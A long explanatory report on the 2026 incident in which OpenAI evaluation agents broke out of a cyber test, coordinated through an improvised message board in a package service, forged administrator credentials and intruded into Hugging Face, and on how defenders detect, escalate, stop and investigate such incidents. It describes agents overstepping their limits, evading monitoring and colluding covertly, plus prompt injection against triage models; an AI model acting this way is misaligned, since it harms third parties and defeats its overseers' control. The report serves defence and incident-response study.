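According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the longer report that Hugging Face released on July 27, the signals came from several sources, including the SIEM and runtime analysis, which monitors programs as they run. Most of the agents' actions gave little cause for alarm on their own. The timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes having to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new paths. Most of the attempts failed, and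 the successful path was hidden among them.

In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale counts 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 17,600 actions investigators recovered. The base-rate problem therefore existed even within the intrusion. An analyst who opened a few alerts at random would probably have found failed probes and could have concluded that the defences were working.

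Secondary accounts disagree about where detection broke down. noze writes that the signals were never correlated into a single picture during the attack. Hatagale writes that the software did correlate them but did not raise the severity of the resulting alert or page the on-call team. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face credits correlation with finding the intrusion, which favours Hatagale's version, although the correlation may have come late. noze and Hatagale agree that the severity was too low.

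The intrusion ran over a weekend, which made this worse. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' entry into production systems to Saturday, July 11, and their loss of access to Monday, July 13. According to noze, the last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor these summaries of its timeline give the time of the first alert or when someone opened it. On Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that staff recognised it around Monday.

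The agents were inside for about two and a half days, so the delay between the first alert and the cut was at most that long and could have been much shorter. Even a few hours mattered, because the agents took 7,677 recovered actions on Saturday alone, an average of 320 an hour, though some of these were outside Hugging Face's systems.

SANS, a security training company, used Hugging Face's debrief for security leaders to describe how such an attack would look to other teams. In its scenario, alerts arrive over a weekend with the wrong severity, and nobody on call is paged. The scenario is partly generic, so it is weak evidence of the exact sequence of events at Hugging Face. But SANS also quotes a question from the debrief whose premise was that there had been alerts and that "they did not rise to the right level."

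Some of the signals look strong in hindsight. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. Ordinary workloads should seldom produce such a series of denials, so a rule could have counted them and paged someone. OpenNMS proposes an alarm for unusual growth in the number of machines on a network, because it says the agents enrolled 181 new nodes in Hugging Face's private network. Hatagale also counts 181 enrolments. But noze describes 181 enrolled devices that the agents could reach, and if those devices were already there, the alarm would not have gone off.

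Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This fixes the last step of the pipeline, but an alert still has to be rated high-severity first. For attacks of this kind, SANS recommends severity rules that can page someone even if no single event is critical. A points system does this if it adds up each account's points over several days and across machines.

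### Severity when the suspect is an agent

Practice 3 of the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is to "Monitor for Unexpected Activity". A rule for detecting unexpected activity needs a description of what the developer expects, and the guidance's practices on preparation supply part of that description. Under those practices, developers should give each agent instructions that state the scope of its task and any limits. Agents that need network access should go through a monitored gateway that records each request. Developers should also map and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

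The same guidance calls for organisations to set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. But it lists severity scores for these incidents as an area for future work, so for now developers have to devise their own.

An ordinary severity scale measures damage, so it would underrate many of these events. If an agent tries to open another run's files and the system blocks it, no data is lost, and a conventional SIEM might rate the event as low severity. The attempt may still matter a great deal, because the same model may be running in a thousand other containers, one of which may have weaker controls. A developer could raise the severity score when a blocked agent tries another route, because the second attempt is less likely to be an honest mistake.

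Paging someone for every attempt would be impractical. The agencies tell developers to design controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations. If a developer ran 100,000 tasks a day and agents exceeded their limits in 0.5 per cent of them, paging for each would mean 500 pages a day. Staff need to be paged for the few attempts that involve credentials, outside networks or model weights, and to review the rest as a group to see whether the rate is rising.

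### Language models in triage

A language model can read far more alerts than an analyst can. In a typical system, software gives the model an alert and related records, such as the account's recent logins. The model may then search the SIEM for more evidence before writing a verdict with its reasons. In a version Elastic describes, fixed queries first close obvious false alarms without a model. AI agents then investigate the remaining alerts on endpoints, cloud services and office software, and a final agent reviews their work and writes the verdict into the case file.

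Elastic says this cuts a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* gives a figure of under four minutes, based on measurements by the company's customers. It also cites a 2025 survey in which only 9 per cent of practitioners said they were very confident in AI-generated alerts. Both companies sell these tools, and their time figures don't measure how many real attacks the tools dismiss.

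Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can also mislead. In the earlier example, 99.9 per cent of the alerts were false. A tool that closed every alert without reading it would be 99.9 per cent accurate and would never find an intruder. A useful evaluation has to report the share of real attacks the tool kept open separately from the share of false alarms it closed.

Suppose a model closes 99 per cent of the 10,000 false alerts and keeps 95 per cent of the 9.9 true ones. An analyst has about 110 alerts to read each day, of which 9 or 10 are real. That is a manageable queue, and precision has risen from 0.1 to nearly 9 per cent. The benefit depends on the model's mistakes being spread across unrelated alerts. If it misclassifies one kind of activity, it may close every alert that an intruder triggers.

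An intruder can deliberately cause such a mistake through prompt injection against the monitoring system. Alerts contain text that outsiders choose, including file names, web requests and the names programs send when they connect. Text that presents the activity as an approved test, or that tells the model to close the alert, could change the model's verdict.

Misleading text can also get into the logs by accident. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, reported for SANS that agents' monologues filled parts of the Hugging Face record, along with benchmark code that looked like rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence). A triage model could treat an agent's mistaken account of its own work as fact.

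Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the model is allowed to do. A fixed rule can page someone about the most serious events, such as an unapproved read of model weights, however the model classifies them. Developers can give the model read-only access to the SIEM, so that a successful injection cannot delete records or switch off rules. Staff can also review a sample of the alerts the model closes, though this is better for measuring its error rate than for catching one intruder. If the model wrongly closed ten alerts from an intrusion and staff reviewed a random 1 per cent of all closed alerts, they would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten.

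Some models may also refuse to examine an alert. When Hugging Face sent attack commands to commercial models during its later investigation, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. A triage system could have the same problem with its most serious alerts, since those are the most likely to contain attack code. If the model refuses to examine an alert, the system should pass it to a person.

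Hugging Face's experience is encouraging because its system flagged a real intrusion in a busy production environment. But it is a single case, and the disclosure gives no figures for how many alerts the system examined, how many it closed, or how often it was wrong.

### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials address the base-rate problem directly, because their false-positive rate can be close to zero.

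To make a decoy access key, a security team creates a key with no permissions and leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a configuration file or a store of secrets. A rule then raises a highest-severity alert whenever anyone tries to log in with the key. If every decoy is different, the one that triggers the alert shows which machine or file the intruder has read. Teams can also make larger decoys, and Lee suggests fake package registries and whole fake clusters.

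Speed makes an intruder more likely to trigger a decoy. Suppose one in 20 of the credentials within reach is a decoy and the intruder cannot tell which. The chance of using at least one decoy in *k* attempts is about 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*. A patient human who tries three credentials has a 14 per cent chance of triggering a decoy, while an agent that tries 60, which may take only minutes, has a 95 per cent chance.

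In July 2026, agents collected credentials in bulk. At Hugging Face they read one secret object that held 136 keys, according to Hatagale, and a week later agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store. A decoy secret among the 956 could have raised an alarm as soon as an agent read it, if the store logged reads and an alert rule covered them. According to SANS, Hugging Face's team said in the debrief that it should have had decoys in place.

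It is less certain that AI agents will keep falling for decoys. The Stack quotes Lee on decoy systems, known as honeypots, as saying that agents "cannot tell a honeypot from production". In his article for SANS, Lee claims only that they cannot easily do so. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the Hugging Face intrusion tested neither. Models can learn about decoys from published security advice, and an agent that suspected them might try fewer credentials. That would lower the chance of an alarm, but also slow the agent down and give responders more time.

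Decoys also fail if an intruder finds a powerful real credential early. At Hugging Face, one shared credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters, so they had less need to try other credentials.

An AI developer's own agents may set off these decoy alarms too. A coding agent whose login fails might search nearby files for another key and try the first one it finds. The developer would want to know, because the agent has used a credential nobody gave it. But if this happened every day, staff would begin to treat decoy alerts like those from any other noisy rule, so the developer would have to correct the agents' behaviour or move the decoys out of the agents' usual path.

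## Who is called, and who can stop the work

Once an alert pages someone, the outcome depends on whom that person can call and what they are allowed to stop. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert two weeks before the company's agents ran their first command at Hugging Face. They traced it to the right evaluation, then advised that the evaluation could continue. People making this decision often have incomplete evidence and little time, and they know that stopping the work will interrupt a colleague's experiment. Response teams therefore try to settle in advance who decides and on what grounds.

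### The people in a response

The on-call analyst usually sees the alert first. In large companies, analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) triage alerts and hand confirmed incidents to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Smaller companies use the same people for both jobs. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock with analysts who work 40 hours a week takes at least 168 / 40 = 4.2 of them, before holidays and illness. Many companies reduce the number they need by letting analysts sleep and paging them for severe alerts, which delays the response while they wake up, log in and read the evidence.

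The analyst then calls the system owner, the team that runs the affected machine or experiment. Owners know whether the behaviour is normal and what will break if it stops. An AI developer may have several owners for one incident, such as the researcher running the evaluation, the team running the cluster and another team maintaining a shared service. The analyst asks for their advice, but owners have a stake in keeping their work running, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them alone.

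If the event is serious, an incident commander takes charge. The commander assigns tasks, keeps track of what the team knows and makes the main decisions, but normally leaves the technical work to others. Fire services in California developed this system in the 1970s, after agencies had struggled to coordinate on large wildfires. The 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes Google's version, in which one person commands, a second leads the people changing the affected system, a third keeps everyone else informed and a fourth plans ahead, for example by arranging the next shift. Only the group led by the second person may change the affected system during the incident, so that engineers don't undo each other's repairs.

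Lawyers join early because an incident can create duties to notify others and preserve evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Lawyers may also direct the investigation so that legal privilege keeps some of its papers confidential. The October 2026 guidance from the US agencies does not cover privilege, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to plan for it. OpenAI hired outside counsel after the Hugging Face intrusion, and CrowdStrike assisted those lawyers as an expert. This arrangement can make staff more careful about what they write down, so they may leave out notes that the next shift needs.

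Outside specialists bring skills that few companies need every week, such as recovering deleted files. They can also check the company's conclusions. Many companies sign a contract with a specialist firm in advance so they don't have to negotiate terms during an intrusion.

When the suspect is an AI agent, the team also needs people who know how the developer trained it. OpenAI concluded that these cases can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, addresses its guidance on AI incidents to SOCs, CSIRTs, chief AI officers, chief information security officers and other senior managers. Involving more people brings in more knowledge, but it also makes it easier for each team to assume that another has taken charge.

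### Severity levels

An incident's severity level determines whom the analyst calls and how fast. It can also determine which work each person may stop. The table shows one possible scheme for an AI developer.

| Level | Example | Who is called | Who may stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent makes one blocked request to a forbidden address | An analyst, in working hours | The owner may stop the run |
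| Medium | An agent keeps trying new routes after a block | The on-call analyst and the evaluation's owner | The analyst may stop the run |
| High | An agent uses a shared service to reach other machines or other runs | An incident commander, with security and research staff, at any hour | The analyst may stop every run of that evaluation |
| Critical | An agent or intruder reaches model weights or another company's systems | Executives, lawyers and outside specialists as well | The commander may stop all use of the model |

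In this scheme, an analyst can stop a dangerous evaluation before the commander joins the call. The severity level depends on what the agent tried or gained, not on the damage. Analysts also have to raise the level as they learn more. For example, a network scanning alert might start as medium and become high when they discover the agent is working through a shared service.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends similar thresholds. Companies would decide in advance when scanning, unauthorised access, use of credentials or attempts to bypass controls become an incident, and set a fixed response to each. Staff would isolate the agent first, then investigate before restoring its access.

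### What developers have published about their teams

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the July intrusion. Once it understood the scope of the incident, teams from across the company reported regularly to its executives. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits outside management, oversees safety and security practices. Both helped review the investigation and the repairs, but OpenAI does not describe either as the body that on-call staff should call in an emergency.

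O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, a chapter from Google staff, describes a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which a team can replay a real incident. The exercise comes from the engineers who keep Google's services running, who usually deal with outages. To practice for an attack, a security team has to add an opponent who looks for another way in after the team repairs the first fault.

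In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, Anthropic also committed to writing and rehearsing procedures for several emergencies, including a security incident involving model weights.

Plans and drills don't show how quickly a team reacts. The TechRadar article by Mitiga's co-founder gives two examples of delay outside OpenAI. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had caused a breach in May. These cases suggest that OpenAI is not the only developer slow to recognize incidents, but they don't establish a typical response time, because the co-founder chose them to support an argument and his company sells security services.

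### OpenAI's alarms from May to July

OpenAI's technical report gives times for many of the events before and after the intrusion. The last column below shows each time relative to the first confirmed request that agents relayed to an outside host through the shared package service.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Days since the first relay |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, 18:24 | Agents relay a request to an outside host | 0 |
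| June 27 | A port-sweep alert leads to an investigation; the evaluation continues | about 32 |
| July 5, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after an outage | 40 |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | about 42 |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 42 |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face worker | 46 |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual calls to identity services | 54 |
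| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation | 54 |

Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what anyone did next. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk by OpenAI staff to date the start of OpenAI's training of a new "highly persistent" model to June 11, sixteen days after the first relay. That model had access to the package service and to the messages earlier agents had left there. It appears to be the model that later led the intrusion.

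The June 27 alert was for a port sweep. Responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. At that point, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the package service the evening before, and on June 29 they began to run their own code on it.

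OpenAI did not declare an incident until an outage forced it to. The agents' activity overloaded the package service late on July 4, and responders who came to restore it the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes. They took the service offline, and a rebuilt version was running 5 hours and 26 minutes after they had opened the incident. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Responders had found the board on June 27, but eight days later the finding had not reached those leaders.

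Cyber evaluations restarted on July 7, and agents reached an outside website within about 24 hours. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart in its account.

The Hugging Face intrusion was over by the time of the next reported alert, on July 19, which led to a full response from OpenAI. The alert came 53 days, 17 hours and 39 minutes after the first relay on May 26, and 7 days, 19 hours and 56 minutes after the first command on a Hugging Face worker. The longer interval isn't a true dwell time, because some staff had seen part of the activity near the beginning.

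Responders then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the evaluation. During that time, agents read the 956 secrets and created another administrator account. OpenAI has not explained how its staff spent those hours. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the first shutdown came at 10:37. By OpenAI's dates, the June 27 alert fell on a Saturday and the July 5 incident on a Sunday. Three weekend alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but agents work through weekends, so a developer can't assume it will need its specialists only during office hours.

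### Failed escalation or poor visibility

IANS and Axios both present the case mainly as one in which staff had warnings and did not act on them. The record up to July 5 supports this account. One team saw the disallowed access in May, and a monitoring tool worked in June. Responders identified the source of the traffic and understood much of what the agents were doing. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

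The June 27 decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Responders would have expected some network scanning from a hacking test. OpenAI's report also lists the alerts that turned out to matter, while the staff on duty may have handled many harmless ones that looked similar. Even so, they had found separate runs exchanging messages through a service meant for software packages, and there is no obvious reason to do that when the task is to exploit an assigned target. A call to a researcher who knew the evaluation might have changed the advice.

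After July 7, the evidence points more towards poor visibility. OpenAI describes no alert between the restart and July 19. In those twelve days, agents broke into Hugging Face and again forged administrator credentials for the package service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison, OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Without that conversation, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link the cases.

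Jake Williams, a consultant quoted by IANS, argues that OpenAI's security team was negligent because it knew agents were exploiting the package service but didn't add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. OpenAI did respond with technical repairs on July 5 and 6. His criticism of the monitoring is still convincing, because agents had just exploited the service and more were about to use it.

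Poor escalation in June probably contributed to poor visibility in July. If the leaders had known about the message board, they would have had a reason to watch for a new one after the restart. Agents began using the new one on July 8 at 16:01 UTC, three days before the first command at Hugging Face. It is less certain that stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI stopped the package service on July 5, but the agents found another flaw soon after it returned. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to learn what the agents were doing and close more of their routes.

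### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's August plan covers alerts from software that examines models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Until then, OpenAI had aimed this monitoring mainly at staff use of coding agents, with less attention to research workloads. Under the new rules:

- The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after it surfaces a concern.
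- The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour.
- Staff who receive a page may end the experiment.
- If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, work must stop after the half hour unless staff can show that the alert is a mistake, even if nobody has proved that an agent caused harm.

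The times from July 19 give a rough idea of the benefit. If the same rule had applied to the tool that raised the alert at 12:03, the teams would have paused the evaluation at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. This assumes that notification took the full 30 minutes and that the teams then spent 30 minutes without reaching a conclusion. With an immediate page, they would have paused the evaluation at 12:33. An hour is still a long delay, because agents can take hundreds of actions in that time.

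How staff define a false alert matters a great deal. In June, an analyst could have called the port-sweep alert false because the traffic came from a known evaluation rather than an intruder. OpenAI is developing severity triggers that would make this mistake harder to make, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security controls. The message board would have met the trigger for unauthorised coordination whether or not the agents had permission to scan.

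OpenAI also plans to settle who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The August report does not assign these decisions to particular roles. Until the company does so, senior staff who disagree during an incident may still have to work out which of them is in charge.

Some of the tools were also unfinished in August. OpenAI was developing a way to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of task. It had needed one in July. Responders shut down all reported workloads of the affected model family by July 23, but then found another checkpoint of that family still running and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI was also working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time.

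### The cost of a false stop

Every rule that makes it easier to stop work will also stop some harmless work. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. If staff pause it for an hour to investigate and lose another hour's work because the run has to restart from its last checkpoint, the false alarm costs 10,000 chips × $3 an hour × 2 hours = $60,000 in computing time.

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *C* the cost of a false stop and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

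*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be $6 million, the team should stop the run whenever the chance of a real incident is above about 1 per cent. Stopping an evaluation on 100 chips for the same two hours would lose only $600, so the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent. Evaluations should therefore be much easier to stop than large training runs. The harm is the hardest number to estimate, especially when most of it would fall on another company. The calculation also assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm.

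Ten false stops a week, at two hours each, would take up 20 of the large training run's 168 hours, or 12 per cent. Researchers would soon complain, and on-call staff would feel pressure to find a reason to dismiss each alert before the half hour ended. A strict rule therefore needs accurate alerts. It also helps if the company doesn't penalise analysts for false stops made in good faith, because they work alongside the colleagues who lose a day's work and usually don't know the possible victim.

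Better records also reduce the disruption from stopping work. Japan AISI warns that companies may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension" if they cannot establish the scope of an AI incident. Many runs at OpenAI shared one credential. If 50 evaluations share a credential, responders may have to stop all 50 to be sure of stopping the right one.

Automatic shutdown also has drawbacks. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. If a developer paused all agents whenever their monitor went down, research would stop for almost nine hours a year even if the monitor worked 99.9 per cent of the time. An intruder could also trigger false alarms to delay a competitor. Developers can limit both problems by pausing agents without deleting their state, so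 that harmless runs can resume where they stopped.

A developer could let any on-call analyst stop an evaluation but require a more senior person to approve restarting it, because stopping by mistake wastes time, while restarting by mistake can give an agent access again to the flaw it was exploiting.

### Practice 2 and the work before an incident

Practice 2 of the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is to "Build Organizational and Personnel Response Readiness". National Law Review summarises it together with the first practice, on technical controls. The measures for both include severity scores, drills, independent outside auditors and channels for reporting problems to the organisation. Companies should also assess the risks before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, although one assessment can cover several runs.

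Under this scheme, work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. That would make a named person responsible for a decision like the July 7 restart, but it would not have corrected what OpenAI's leaders understood at the time. A leader who had heard that a package service was compromised, but not that agents were cooperating through it, might well have approved the same restart. The assessment is useful only if the responders who investigated earlier alerts contribute to it.

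A drill could test for this weakness. The organiser might give an on-call analyst a port-sweep alert and have another employee play the system owner and explain that the traffic comes from a hacking test. The analyst passes if she asks what the test permits and calls someone who knows the model. A new shift then takes over and must decide whether the evaluation may restart. If the new shift doesn't know about the message board, the company has the same fault that OpenAI had in July. IANS also recommends exercises in which an agent pursues a legitimate goal by unintended means, because staff who have only practised with malicious intruders may not recognise this behaviour.

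Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share the work. During an evaluation by an outside company, the evaluator may control the machines while the developer controls access to the model. Either could then stop the test, but each may expect the other to notice a problem. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's notice of the workshop report, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. Meanwhile, the two sides can write into their contract who answers a page and who may end a run.

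An incident may also become too large for any company to manage. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases where human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI system and the consequences could be catastrophic. The July intrusion was far smaller, and OpenAI could still switch off its own agents. An analyst who cannot switch off the company's agents needs to know whom to call outside the company.

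## Investigation of what the intruder did

Investigators have to find out which machines the intruder entered, which data and credentials they took, and whether they left themselves a way back in. Responders need the answers to decide what to rebuild, and lawyers need them to decide whom to notify. Much of the evidence is on machines that responders are about to wipe, so the investigation starts during containment.

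### Preserving evidence

Investigators usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first. A machine's memory holds its running programs, open connections and decryption keys, which are lost when the machine is switched off. Responders often cut the machine's network access but leave it running until they have copied its memory. They then make a disk image, a complete copy of the disk that can include the remains of deleted files. They compute a hash of the image and record everyone who handles it, so they can show later that nobody changed it. They also pause the scheduled deletion of old logs on other systems.

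At an AI developer, a copy of a server's memory may contain readable model weights, so outside specialists may have to examine the copy inside the developer's network instead of taking it to their own laboratory.

Once a container is gone, investigators have to rely on what other systems recorded. In OpenAI's case, messages that agents had left in the shared package service were still there after the agents' containers were gone. A July 20, 2026 copy of the relevant part of the service's cache held about 20 million files and folders, according to Redwood Research.

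Other evidence was outside the company, in files that OpenAI's agents had stored in a public account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders removed the files from public view and preserved them. Deleting them would have protected the credentials inside but destroyed the evidence that later connected the agents to Hugging Face.

### Aligning clocks and building a timeline

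Investigators can combine records from different machines only if they know how far apart the clocks are. In the earlier example of the malicious charting package, the laptop recorded the theft of cloud keys at 10:02:19. Suppose the cloud provider's log shows someone using those keys at 10:01:50, 29 seconds earlier. An investigator who didn't know the clocks disagreed might wrongly conclude that the keys had leaked some other way.

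To check, she looks for an event that both systems recorded, such as the researcher's own login that morning. If the laptop recorded it at 9:31:00 and the cloud log at 9:30:00, the laptop's clock is about a minute fast. The corrected time of the theft is then 10:01:19, 31 seconds before the first use of the keys.

The investigator then merges the corrected records into one timeline and notes the source of each entry. She works backwards from the first alert to find how the intruder got in, and forwards to find what they reached. She also needs to explain any gaps in the timeline. If a sensor that normally reports every minute sent nothing for an hour, the intruder may have switched it off.

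### Following the credentials

Investigators next list every credential the intruder could have read, including those the intruder apparently never used, because a thief could use a stolen password months later. For each credential, they identify the systems it opens and search those systems' logs for its use. If the search reveals another compromised machine, they add that machine's credentials to the list and repeat the process until they find nothing new.

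This method fails if the intruder steals a signing key, which a service uses to create valid login tokens. noze reports that the agents found such a key at Hugging Face and made their own short-lived tokens. Investigators could not trace these tokens to a theft, because nobody had stolen them. In such a case, investigators have to compare the tokens a service accepted with those it issued, or treat every login since the key was stolen as suspect.

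Investigators also have to look for anything the intruder left behind. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

Finally, investigators test specific claims about how far the intruder got, such as whether they copied a flagship model. They check whether any compromised account could open the model, whether any compromised machine could reach the store that holds it, whether the store logged a read, and how much data left the network. If investigators can establish that no compromised account could open the model or that no compromised machine could reach the store, they can rule out direct access to the store, but not theft of a copy kept elsewhere.

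### What "no evidence of access" establishes

Companies often report that they found no evidence of access to a system. How reassuring this is depends on whether access would have left evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before investigators search the logs, that the intruder reached the system. Let *d* be the probability that the logs would reveal it if so. When the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

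*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If *p*, the probability before the search, is 30 per cent and the logs would reveal 95 per cent of such intrusions, an empty search lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If the logs would reveal only 20 per cent, the probability falls only to about 26 per cent. In both cases a company could truthfully report that it found no evidence of such an intrusion, so readers need to know which logs it searched, which dates they cover and whether the intruder could have altered them.

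Some of Hugging Face's findings rest on more than a lack of evidence of tampering or theft. It compared its published software packages and container images with their expected hashes, and they matched. This shows that the files were unaltered, provided the agents could not change the list of expected hashes. According to noze, network flow logs also ruled out bulk copying from an internal database the agents had read. Flow logs would be much less useful for ruling out the theft of a few rows.

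### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. This period is about two days longer than the agents spent inside Hugging Face because it includes their preparations elsewhere.

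The most useful records came from a publicly accessible sandbox outside Hugging Face's systems, which the agents had taken over and used as their base. A user of another infrastructure company hosted the sandbox. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs there while working to stop the intrusion. Investigators matched the log entries to commands and to answers submitted to the evaluation, then compared the entries with Hugging Face's records from its data-processing machines, containers and API.

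Actions that appear in both sets of records are well supported. An action that appears only in the agents' log may have been a failed attempt, or Hugging Face's systems may not have recorded it. The total is probably too low, because it counts only actions the team could recover. Most victims would have less evidence, since they would rarely have access to a machine where the attacker had kept such detailed logs.

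The agents had split much of the data they moved into pieces and encrypted it. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and that investigators found the rest after they worked out the encryption.

Hugging Face gave the log of 17,600 actions to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The agents also extracted indicators of compromise, which are addresses, file hashes and other traces that defenders can search for on other systems. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that this took hours instead of the usual days. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, just to read the log.

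Hugging Face checked the results against its own platform logs and also hired outside forensic specialists. Neither its first disclosure nor noze's summary gives an error rate for the models. Other evidence came from HiddenLayer (2026), a security company whose monitoring had captured the contents and edit histories of two public repositories the agents used to pass data. OpenAI's August report, which drew on records from the agents' side, described the same two ways into the data-processing system.

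### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models hosted by their providers. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. A request to explain an exploit can be identical whether it comes from an investigator or an attacker, and a filter usually has no proof of who sent it. If providers exempted anyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would make the same claim.

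The Stack reported that the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's filters. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines, which also avoided sending the attack data to an outside provider. The data included credentials, some of which might still have worked.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an incident "you can’t have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His company distributes open models, so he has a commercial interest in recommending them. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, where it advised defenders to test a capable local model before they need one but did not oppose safety measures on hosted models.

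Model providers can also verify defenders in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as programmes that control access to the models best at cybersecurity. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to expand access through Daybreak and loosen its cyber safeguards for participants. Verification would help only companies that enrolled before an incident, and they would still have to send their evidence to the provider. A company that uses a local model avoids both limitations but needs enough hardware to run it.

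### How two investigations became one

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's responders found that agents had copied a signing key from the package service to an outside site. An artifact involved in that theft led them to the Organization 1 account, which the agents had used to store credentials, attack code and responses from other systems.

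On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from this account and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service.

The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used had been exposed online, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. But the account and the hostname made a coincidence very unlikely.

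Each company had evidence the other needed. Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack but wrote on July 16 that it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' stored files and could identify the evaluation that produced them. If Hugging Face knew of the Organization 1 account by July 16 and had named it publicly, OpenAI could have searched for it four days earlier. But naming it could also have led other people to the credentials stored there. Companies can avoid this by exchanging such details privately if they know whom to contact.

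### Breaches found in old evaluation runs

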